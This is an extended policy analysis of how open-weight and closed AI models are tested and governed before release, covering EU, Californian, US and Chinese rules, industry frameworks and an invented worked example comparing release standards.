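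Waiting for demonstrated harm works tolerably when the harm is frequent and each case is limited, because regulators can count cases and respond, although they still can't recall the weights. Nonconsensual sexual images already met this standard in early 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues found clear harm from open image models. The standard works badly for the rare but enormous attack that Amodei fears, because the absence of past attacks is weak evidence of safety.

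Requiring developers to prove safety has the opposite problem, because no developer could do it. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang, who quotes him, adds that in the same month, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its new Claude Opus 4.6 might help state programmes with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 anyway, as a closed model it could monitor and withdraw. If a government let developers publish weights only after ruling out this risk, it would in effect ban the most capable open models, and Amodei says he doesn't want such a ban.

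A requirement to test is weaker than a requirement to prove safety, but how much weaker depends on which results would block a release. Amodei's post doesn't specify this, or whether testers should compare an open model with other downloadable models, with closed models or with a fixed limit. His proposal could therefore be quite permissive or very strict. The letter is just as unclear about how much harm someone would have to demonstrate and who would have to be convinced.

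Better measurement cannot fully settle whether to release a model's weights, because two people can accept the same estimate of marginal risk and still reasonably disagree. Kapoor and colleagues said that their framework was not a complete method for deciding on releases, because it leaves out the benefits of openness, the downsides of withholding a model, and dangers that nobody has thought of.

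### Matching the depth of testing to the model

OpenAI's study needed specialist data, a powerful training system and a great deal of computing power. Requiring a similar study from a university with a small language model would stop useful releases and reveal little about catastrophic risk. Amodei's proposal exempts such models. It is harder to decide how much testing to require for models that are neither harmless nor obviously dangerous.

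In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation methods, mostly designed for closed models, overlook risks specific to open weights. They propose four criteria for proportional evaluation and review 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none, so claims that the other 36 pose low marginal risk usually have little evidence to support them. The review assessed developers' evaluations, however, and doesn't show that these models are dangerous. Mandatory testing would therefore be a large change for most open-weight developers.

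*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) offers a way to decide how much testing is enough. Evaluators start with a method that is just informative enough for the decision and choose its least burdensome version. They move to more demanding tests if the first results are inconclusive, suggest a higher risk, or are so high that the test can no longer measure the model's ability. The later tests might use more realistic tasks, longer runs or extra tools. Nobody yet has a good way to measure how much an evaluation reveals and weigh that against its burden, so evaluators must still use their judgement.

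The choice of baseline also determines which models get the most thorough tests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves the most intensive evaluation, with outside audits and continuous monitoring, for open releases that exceed the best closed models. GLM-5.3 would probably not have qualified, since closed models were clearly better at building attacks when Z.ai published it. Yet it was far ahead of its open-weight predecessor, and attackers could download it. A rule that also required intensive evaluation when a model clearly exceeded other open-weight models would have covered it.

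Even the first, inexpensive round of tests should include a version of the model with its refusals removed. Otherwise a model can appear harmless just because it declined to answer, as gpt-oss did on the questions about biological threats. A small developer could afford to remove refusals even if it could never repeat OpenAI's whole study.

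## How do existing laws and commitments treat open and closed models?

Most of the main laws and agreements on AI set out a procedure in which developers test a model, decide whether its risks are acceptable and explain the decision. None names a capability so dangerous that every developer must keep the weights private. Open-weight developers can follow this procedure as well as closed ones, but they have more trouble with duties that continue after release, such as monitoring how people use a model or withdrawing it.

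### Europe spares open models some paperwork

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer AI models in Europe, even if their offices are elsewhere. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* gives developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, four duties:

- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and show it to the authorities on request;
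- explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it;
- have a policy for obeying copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare either set of documentation. It still needs the copyright policy and the public summary of its training data, even if it keeps the data itself private.

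To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. According to The Next Web, a ban on commercial use or a special rule for companies with many users disqualifies a licence. DeepSeek's MIT licence appears to qualify, but Meta's Llama licence would fail because it has a special rule for very large companies.

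The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes this risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to a statement by the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice, hosted by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Developers of these models must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under *Recital 104*, part of the Act's preamble, an open licence does not by itself excuse them from these duties.

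European legislators therefore accepted openness as a substitute for some paperwork but not for a risk assessment. Foreign developers normally have to appoint a representative in the EU, but Article 54(6) exempts open-source developers, again only if their models carry no systemic risk. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists this as one of four open-source exemptions. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, kept the exemption in Article 53 and its exception for systemic risk.

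### What the Code of Practice requires of an open-weight developer

Developers can show that they meet their duties under the Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out the safety rules for models with systemic risk. An open-weight developer can follow most of these rules, though some require different methods once the weights are public.

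| Subject | What signatories promise | What an open-weight developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to release | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, and restrict or recall the model if necessary | Decide before publication, because it cannot recall copies |
| Safeguards | Make them robust against jailbreaks and retraining, given how the model will reach users | Filter the training data or hold back the weights at first |
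| Monitoring | Gather information about the model's effects after release | Search software repositories, known malware and public forums |
| Outside testing | Give independent evaluators access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Let them download the public version, and supply a version without refusals if it has one |
| Security | Protect the weights from theft | Protect them until publication |
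| Reporting | Justify the decision to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, before release | Do the same as a closed developer |

The rule on safeguards is probably the hardest to satisfy, because trained refusals hardly count as robust. Signatories must also allow a safety margin in case people bypass or disable safeguards, and a developer that publishes weights should assume that someone will. It needs either a more durable safeguard, such as filtered training data, or evidence that the model would be acceptable without one. Its report to the AI Office must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when its capabilities are fully elicited, which resembles the worst-case testing that OpenAI did on gpt-oss.

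Developers can monitor the use of open-weight models, but much less effectively than the use of models on their own servers. Signatories have two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The developer of an open-weight model may first hear of such an incident from the victim, if the victim learns which model the attacker used.

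The Code sets no common limit on risk. Each signatory defines its own risk levels, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached, and explains which it would accept. Two signatories could therefore get identical test results and make opposite decisions about publishing the weights. The AI Office can challenge a poor justification, but it has no agreed threshold to hold signatories to.

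The Code also lets open releases reduce the security duties of other developers. A signatory doesn't have to protect a model's weights if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. This makes sense when a thief would gain nothing from stealing the weights. But the clause doesn't specify which capabilities to compare, and a model can be weaker in general and still better at something dangerous. Under a loose reading, for example, the release of Kimi K3 might have excused a developer from protecting a closed model that was slightly weaker overall but better at exploits.

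### Mistral signed the Code and Meta refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral as a signatory alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba are not listed.

Mistral's signature suggests that a company can accept the Code and still publish weights. The signature is weaker evidence that Mistral already met the Code's standard. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reported, in the month the Code was published, that Mistral offered only a framework for moderating what users type, without further tests of its models' capabilities. Signing was also a fairly small burden for Mistral, since the Act binds it anyway and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork.

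Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and objected that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. These objections would also apply to closed models, so Meta's refusal to sign the Code doesn't show that open-weight developers cannot comply. Meta is still bound by the law. A developer that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way, and the Commission assesses whether that is adequate.

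The absence of Chinese developers is a more serious problem, because they publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The EU AI Act covers the models they offer in Europe, but a fine after publication would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

### California makes developers keep their own promises

California's SB 53 is closer to a disclosure law than a release standard. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, it took effect the following January, and the state's attorney general enforces it through civil penalties.

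California's SB 53 covers open release. Under the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from the AI policy archive AGORA, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to others for use, modification or copying. But the law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but would fall outside the Californian law.

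Developers of such models have the heaviest duties if their annual revenue is above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that sets their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. By the time they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. Smaller companies that train equally large models must report critical safety incidents, but they have to publish only basic facts, such as the intended uses and any restrictions.

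Large developers also have to describe how they secure their "unreleased" weights. Because this requirement doesn't cover released weights, an open-weight developer can comply without a special exemption. It has to protect the weights from theft only until it releases them.

California's SB 53 makes a company's own limits enforceable but doesn't require them to be strict. If a framework covered by the law contained Meta's 2025 rule against releasing high-risk models, and the company ignored the rule, the attorney general could seek a penalty. The company could avoid the penalty by changing the rule first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

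The law is less permissive about what a model can be compared against. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer can use this exclusion by citing a textbook that already contains the dangerous information, but not by citing another company's open-weight model, the comparison that made gpt-oss and Inkling look safe. This would help prevent a series of releases from each appearing to add little risk, though it applies only to information and not to skills such as carrying out a long cyberattack.

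SB 53 works less well once a model's weights have been released. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but an open-weight developer will discover fewer incidents. The definition of an incident includes unauthorised modification of weights that leads to death or injury, but a permissive licence authorises nearly everyone to modify them. Harm from a catastrophic risk still counts as an incident, whoever modified the model. However, someone who removes the model's safeguards has no duties under the law unless they are also a frontier developer.

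California's legislators acknowledged gaps in their law, writing into it that models from smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### Washington tests by invitation

Federal policy has never imposed a general restriction on publishing model weights. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor the risks of open-weight models but not to restrict them for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of advanced models to report to the government, but, as Özcan and colleagues note, President Trump cancelled that order in January 2025.

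Since then, testing has depended on agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government institute now called CAISI test their models before release. Reviews became more frequent in the summer of 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6, and that Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model.

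CAISI can test published weights without an agreement, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then a bad result can't stop the release. An agreement to test early is therefore more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The early test of Kimi K3 shows that a model can be tested before its weights are published.

On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered a more formal system for models with advanced hacking skills (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which of these models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help the government choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to require a licence for developing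 or publishing a model.

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. An open-weight developer could comply by giving the government 30 days, then letting selected defenders use the model, and finally publishing the weights. Z.ai followed a similar sequence with its own security partners before it released GLM-5.3.

The framework that followed, by contrast, covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, and mostly affects OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). White House officials went over the framework on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Participation is voluntary, but industry executives told the reporter that skipping the government review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later.

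Reports differ on how far the exemption for open models goes. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for models made by American companies, as Ramkumar does. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the policy would not apply to open models at all. Axios reported that open models are exempt once a developer has released them. If Axios is right, the government could still ask to see a model before its weights are released, when testing is most useful.

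Outsiders could not settle the question because the White House kept the text of its AI testing framework secret. It completed the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for publication. Open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to big companies, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), so most of them could not plan releases around the rules.

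A reasonable argument for the exemption is that American open-weight developers compete with Chinese ones that Washington can't oblige to take part, and that in August the most dangerous American models were closed. But the exemption depends on how a developer releases a model rather than on the model's capabilities. Under the broader reading, Meta could publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 without a federal test, while Anthropic would still face pressure to submit a similarly capable closed model, even though it could switch that model off within hours.

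### China encourages openness and keeps its options open

Chinese leaders call for both open release and control of AI in the same speeches. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source and sharing. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi then turned to awareness of risk and the need to keep AI secure and controllable. China's 2023 rules on generative AI similarly give equal emphasis to development and security. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two for open-weight models.

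Those 2023 rules cover both open and closed models, but they mainly concern censorship, intellectual property and users' rights, and mostly affect companies that run AI services for the Chinese public. A developer that releases weights publicly faces no clear test of whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, includes provisions on open source, but the framework has served as guidance, not law.

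The Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights, formally or informally. Since it did not stop DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, Webster infers that officials found the risks acceptable. Officials also had reasons to welcome the releases, because open models spread Chinese technology abroad, help start-ups attract talent and investment, and suit companies that have too few chips to serve every user themselves.

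Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will change this. Chinese platforms check users' identities and monitor what they write, so someone who used an uncensored model to organise a protest would still have trouble reaching people unnoticed. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem more likely to change it. Eight days after Webster's article, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and Beijing did not publicly intervene.

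This makes it hard to predict what Chinese developers will be allowed to release. They can publish a very capable model today with few formal obligations, but an official could forbid the next release without pointing to a published threshold. American and European negotiators who want a common limit would need to know what the Chinese government considers unacceptable, and it may not have decided.

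### The Seoul commitments brought both sides together

Developers of both open and closed models have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies agreed to them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but also Meta, Mistral and Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

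The commitments also applied to open release, since publishing weights is a way of deploying a model. Signatories promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights, which left them free to publish others. Like the later Californian law, this wording let open and closed developers accept a security rule without agreeing on what to release.

Many signatories kept the promise to publish a framework, including Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. But Özcan and colleagues found no comparable framework from Mistral by July 2025, and that November the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found no public safety framework at three of the developers it compared.

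The published frameworks have similar structures. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluator METR, found that every policy it studied in 2024 used capability thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Developers promised to test whether their models were approaching these thresholds and, if so, to tighten security for the weights and strengthen safeguards on use.

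A promise to secure the weights of a dangerous model seems to imply that the developer won't publish them, but some companies have said so more explicitly than others. Meta's 2025 framework tied release to its risk levels. OpenAI's "High" threshold at least influenced its decision to publish gpt-oss. xAI's framework is looser because, as the Future of Life Institute notes, it allows a release if the expected benefits outweigh a risk found in testing.

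Even a clear threshold is of limited use if nobody can check whether the developer applied it. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Meta released the weights of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment of them against its own framework, which did not commit Meta to publishing one. Meta did better with Muse Spark Open, for which it at least reported the outcome of an assessment.

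Özcan and colleagues warned that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. Something close to this happened in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and Z.ai later published the weights of the similarly capable GLM-5.3. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments, in which each signatory promised to set its own limit, so neither decision clearly broke them.

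## Could one release standard bind both kinds of developer?

A standard that bound both Anthropic and Z.ai would have to set something that the Seoul commitments left to each company: the steps a developer takes before release, how much risk may remain, or the evidence it needs before giving more people access. Both kinds of developer could follow the same steps. They could also share a limit on risk, but it would restrict open-weight developers far more and might keep some models from ever being released openly.

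### Which clauses still work after publication

Most safety frameworks cover the same seven subjects. Publishing the weights leaves some of these clauses intact and makes others nearly useless.

| Clause | Does it carry over to open weights? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Yes | The developer also tests a copy with the safeguards removed |
| Thresholds | Yes, but at a lower level | Filters on the developer's servers no longer count in the model's favour |
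| Outside audit | Yes | The auditor has to finish before release |
| Security of weights | Until release | The developer still guards any fuller version it keeps back |
| Use monitoring | Only in part | Companies that host the model or share copies have to do the watching |
| Incident response | Only in part | The developer can warn people and publish fixes, but others must install them |
| Withdrawal | No | A delay before release has to do the same job |

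Capability tests work well for both kinds of developer, provided they repeat the tests at the right times. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend testing again whenever a developer changes a model's training, tools or release method. A company that sold access to a model and later decided to publish it, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2, would therefore need to test it again, even if the weights were the same.

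The timing of audits matters more for open weights. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for an American federal law, includes a yearly outside audit of each large developer. A yearly audit suits a company that can correct a mistake on its own servers, but if an auditor finds a mistake six months after a developer published the weights, the finding can only improve the next release.

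Some monitoring is possible after a model is published. Concordia AI and Z.ai suggest watching how people abuse similar hosted models, which gives a rough idea of what people do privately with downloaded ones. They also want hosting platforms to check users' identities and monitor use. But people often upload altered copies that lack the original restrictions, and a platform can't monitor a copy that someone runs at home.

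Incident reporting has a similar gap. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) points out that the reporting duty assumes a developer can see how people use its model. An open-weight developer can't, so the duty in effect exempts it. Congress could extend the duty to hosting companies and victims, but it would still have to define an incident. Khan notes that the United States passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022 and four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

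### One invented model under three rules

A common standard could take three forms. It could require all developers to follow the same procedures but leave the release decision to each of them. It could set the same limit for everyone on the risk that remains after safeguards. Or it could sort models into tiers by capability, with more capable models needing more evidence each time access is widened.

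Take an invented model, Heron. Testers remove its safeguards, strengthen its hacking skills and find that it completes 40 of 100 attack tasks. A crude estimate of the remaining risk is:

remaining risk = attack tasks completed × share of harmful attempts that get past the safeguards × share of attacks that still work on real systems

If Heron's developer offers it through an API, its filters let through 10% of harmful attempts. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can remove every safeguard, so the share is 100%. At first, nobody has patched anything and all the attacks work:

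API: 40 × 0.1 × 1 = 4

public weights: 40 × 1 × 1 = 40

Suppose the ceiling is 10. Under the tiered rule, a developer can publish a model after basic tests if it scores no more than 10 on the attack tasks. A model that scores between 10 and 50 has to start on the developer's servers, and one that scores above 50 is for vetted users only. A developer can move a model to a more open stage once the remaining risk at that stage is no more than 10.

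| Rule | Heron as an API | Heron as public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same procedures | Allowed after tests, an audit and a published decision | Allowed after the same steps |
| Same ceiling | Allowed, at 4 | Blocked, at 40 |
| Tiers | Allowed, with monitoring | Has to wait for more evidence |

The first rule burdens small developers most, because tests and audits cost about the same for every company. A lawmaker can deal with that by exempting small developers. The rule's weakness is that Heron's developer can publish the weights at a risk of 40, as long as it explains why.

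The common ceiling on risk restricts open-weight developers much more than developers who release through an API. With filters that stop 90% of attempts, an API would pass even if the model completed all 100 attack tasks. Public weights would pass only if the model completed 10 or fewer, a capability limit ten times lower.

A closed developer would still have to prove that its safeguards work against persistent attackers. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and an attacker can make ten independent attempts before the developer closes the account, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Heron's remaining risk as an API would then be 26, and the API would fail too. An evaluator who tried each harmful request only once would underestimate this risk and favour the closed model.

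Under the tiered rule, Heron starts as a monitored API. If defenders patch enough systems over the next six months to make 80% of its attacks useless, the risk of publishing the weights falls to 40 × 1 × 0.2 = 8, and the developer may publish them. Open-weight developers must therefore wait, and pay to run a service in the meantime. Meta can easily afford this, but a small laboratory that can't host the model itself would need a partner to do it. The tiers also depend on a ceiling, because without one a staged release only delays publication.

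### Lower thresholds for open weights

Z.ai, an open-weight developer, co-wrote the most detailed proposal for open-weight models with Concordia AI. Their framework, published in November 2026, is a companion to a general one that Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many rules in the general framework assume that a developer can monitor use or undo a release, so Concordia AI and Z.ai looked for replacements. The new framework covers only models at or near the frontier in dangerous fields.

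They set the threshold for release by considering four dimensions together:

- *Deployment environment* is where people run the model and who oversees them. Publication makes this hard to predict.
- *Threat source* is whoever or whatever might cause harm. It ranges from ordinary users who copy a jailbreak from the internet to organisations with as much money and skill as a developer.
- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do without safeguards. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of it through further training.
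- *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it, for instance because laboratories that make DNA check what their customers order.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The estimate for Heron works similarly, but Concordia AI and Z.ai give no formula and instead recommend an overall judgement, which may change as defences improve.

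They conclude that thresholds for open weights should be lower, because publication exposes a model to every kind of attacker at once, including amateurs who rely on copies that professionals have altered. They also allow that thresholds could rise over time if people who work with open models get better at finding threats.

The assessment places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights, provided that even a maliciously altered copy would pose an acceptable risk. In the red zone, it suspends the release. Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone, because only a closed developer can keep relying on identity checks, filters and customer oversight. Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore recommend that open-weight developers hold back the public weights at first and offer an API, access for vetted researchers or downloads for approved users.

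Z.ai's public case for GLM-5.3 was that open-source developers should have advanced tools too, so it made a real concession by putting its name to a framework under which some models should stay private. But the framework doesn't contain the numbers needed to decide a difficult case. Concordia AI and Z.ai present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release because Z.ai gave security partners access before publishing. Under their own green-zone rule, though, the decision depends on whether a copy of GLM-5.3 without any safeguards posed an acceptable risk. Z.ai and Anthropic could both apply that rule in good faith and still disagree.

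The two kinds of developer might also disagree about which risks to count. Concordia AI and Z.ai leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it does. Anthropic wants developers to test for loss of control.

### Opening a model in stages

Thinking Machines proposed a more gradual route in July 2026, when it explained its release of Inkling. It asks whether the model is safe and whether the world around it is ready. At each step, a developer should "choose the most open option the evidence supports". The stages could include:

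1. *Early access for defenders*, who use the model to find and patch weaknesses.
2. *Fine-tuning for vetted defenders*, who adapt the model to their own work. The team that won a cybersecurity competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, had trained a model in this way to find and repair software flaws.
3. *Access to the model's internals for vetted safety researchers*, who can study how its safeguards fail.
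4. *Monitored access for the public*, which shows how people try to misuse the model while the developer can still stop them.
5. *Public weights*, if the evidence supports them.

Hosted fine-tuning is the most useful addition to the usual choice between an API and a download. Customers can train the model on their own data with their own methods, while the weights stay on the company's servers. This gives them many of the benefits of open weights, and the company can still monitor them and end their access. An attacker can also do more with it than with an ordinary API. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service called Tinker, would profit from a standard that kept models at the hosted fine-tuning stage for longer.

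The company acknowledges that it hasn't written a complete standard. It still has to decide the hardest parts, which are what evidence justifies moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, what should stop the process and how to measure whether defenders are ready. A developer that wants to publish will nearly always find some evidence in favour, so a binding version would have to specify, before anyone runs the tests, which results would stop a release.

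*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes that government AI safety institutes define risk thresholds and testing methods, because formal international standards take too long to agree on. A developer could then present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the release meets the threshold. Most models would remain open. Models that exceed the threshold but are valuable to science would be available only to credentialed researchers, as sensitive records in some medical databases already are.

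Approved downloads are the weakest part of this plan, because leaked weights give everyone the model, whereas a leaked medical record harms the people in it. Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes where researchers can experiment without receiving the weights. Sandboxes are safer for the most dangerous models, but they again let the developer control who may study those models.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe that OpenAI stress-tested gpt-oss before release, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. They wrote this before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, but their main complaint still applies. A staged standard would mostly slow down careful developers if they were the only ones who followed it.

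### Mandatory tests, with and without the power to block

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for mandatory evaluation in June 2026, OpenAI in a blueprint published on 2 June and Anthropic (2026) in its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days later. The companies agree on public safety frameworks, outside scrutiny, incident reports and security for model weights, but differ on what should happen when a model does badly.

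| Question | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of the most capable models, with the threshold left open | Developers that use over 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and have over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Who evaluates? | The government's testing centre, CAISI, before public release | At least one independent evaluator, at regular intervals |
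| What follows a bad result? | The developer decides, and publishes the findings and its response | Options include fines, a ban on further releases and limits on models already in use |
| What if the evaluator runs out of time? | The developer may release | An agency may treat the evaluation as inadequate |

Khan argues that an evaluator who can't refuse permission doesn't really control release. The deadline weakens the rule further, because it binds least when CAISI has the most work. Khan would rather fund CAISI to match its workload or give it a limited extension when it runs late. OpenAI justifies the deadline by arguing that a slow agency shouldn't hold up useful products. That is reasonable for an API, which the company can quickly correct after release, but it is a poor justification when a developer publishes weights, because a late warning would come after people had downloaded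 them.

Anthropic's options are stronger but fit open weights badly for a different reason. The agency it proposes would mostly act on reports and evaluations that accompany or follow a release. The agency could then order a developer to restrict a model already in use, which would work for Claude but not for a model that users have downloaded. For open weights, it would have to review the evidence before publication. Amodei implies this in his July post, where he asks for testing before release.

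Both companies also want evaluators to judge a model "as deployed", with its safeguards. An evaluator can test an API exactly as customers get it, but public weights have no single deployed form. If the evaluator tests an altered copy, the open model may fail where an equally capable closed one passes. Anthropic says that an agency should hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards, but it also wants the agency to take safeguards into account. Together, these positions amount to the common ceiling in the Heron example, which is worded neutrally but is much harder for open-weight models to meet.

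Anthropic's thresholds would also leave gaps. They cover only companies that exceed both the training threshold and one of the financial thresholds, so a small laboratory with a very capable model could be exempt. This protects universities and start-ups, but a rule meant to cover dangerous weights would need to include such a laboratory. Anthropic suggests adding a capability threshold later.

American lawmakers have moved towards giving the government power to block model releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in early December that would give this power to a new regulator in the Commerce Department. One of these, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, model legislation from the same week, combines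 independent testing with a ban on the most dangerous systems. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI also used stronger language in September, when it asked for evaluation "gates" before deployment. Requiring a licence before release is the only form of blocking that works equally well for models offered through an API and models offered for download. It would also be a large shift from the voluntary White House framework, which Ramkumar reported would exempt American open models.

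### What the Open Secure AI Alliance asks of its members

Open-weight supporters have their own joint project, the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026, as Axios reported, three days after publishing the open letter. The founding statement, Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, lists Mistral, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI among the members, along with security companies and large users of software such as Visa and Uber. It doesn't list Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or any leading Chinese developer.

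Members develop and share open tools for defending software and AI agents. Microsoft, for example, offered a system in which several AI agents look for flaws in software and argue about whether each flaw is real. The statement calls for strong safeguards, rigorous evaluation and clear rules against malicious misuse. But it doesn't require a member to test a model before publishing it, and it doesn't name any result that should stop a release. It also calls on policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets, avoid blanket restrictions and invest in shared tools.

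A week later, the alliance made its most promising contribution to a common standard. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* reported that members were drafting guidelines for collecting confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, warning those affected and publishing lessons. Victims and hosting companies could report incidents that an open-weight developer would never see, which would help close the gap Khan found. The Linux Foundation released the draft for comment on 4 August. However, the draft covers what companies do after something has gone wrong and leaves each member free to decide what to publish.

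### Would a strict limit ban open frontier models?

Many supporters of openness think a common rule would fail because it would be either too weak to matter or strict enough to amount to a ban. In Heron's case, under a ceiling of 10, an API could become more than twice as capable and still pass, while the public weights would already have failed. As models improved, closed developers could add better filters, but open-weight developers could add nothing once attackers had removed their safeguards. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) describes a similar "regulatory cliff". Laws often exempt smaller models, so an open-weight developer does well until its model passes the threshold, and then faces duties designed around closed products.

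Özcan and colleagues accept part of this objection. They ask whether some models will eventually become too capable for any safe open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They think this might be the safest outcome.

The best reply is that a ceiling limits dangerous capability, and a model can be excellent without much of it. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot reduced its ability to write working exploits, and it was still the best open-weight model overall in early December. A developer that filtered dangerous biology out of its training data might pass a strict biological ceiling with little loss to most customers. The reply is weaker for hacking, because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Supporters of a strict ceiling on hacking should admit that it could keep the best coding models closed until defenders had patched enough systems.

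### One developer outside the rule

Even a well-written standard might achieve little if one capable developer ignored it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. If American and European developers accepted a limit and a Chinese company published a model that exceeded it, the developers that complied would lose customers without making anyone much safer.

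Amodei wants testing to be global, and he thinks limited cooperation with China is possible on biological weapons because its government has its own interest in preventing them. A pandemic virus made with the help of a Chinese model could kill people in China too. Z.ai's part in the November framework suggests that at least one Chinese developer is willing to discuss limits, although its participation doesn't mean the Chinese government has agreed to enforce them.

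A rule that binds only some developers also has some value, because it gives defenders time before the most capable developer outside it catches up. That time may shrink, so the rule would need regular review.

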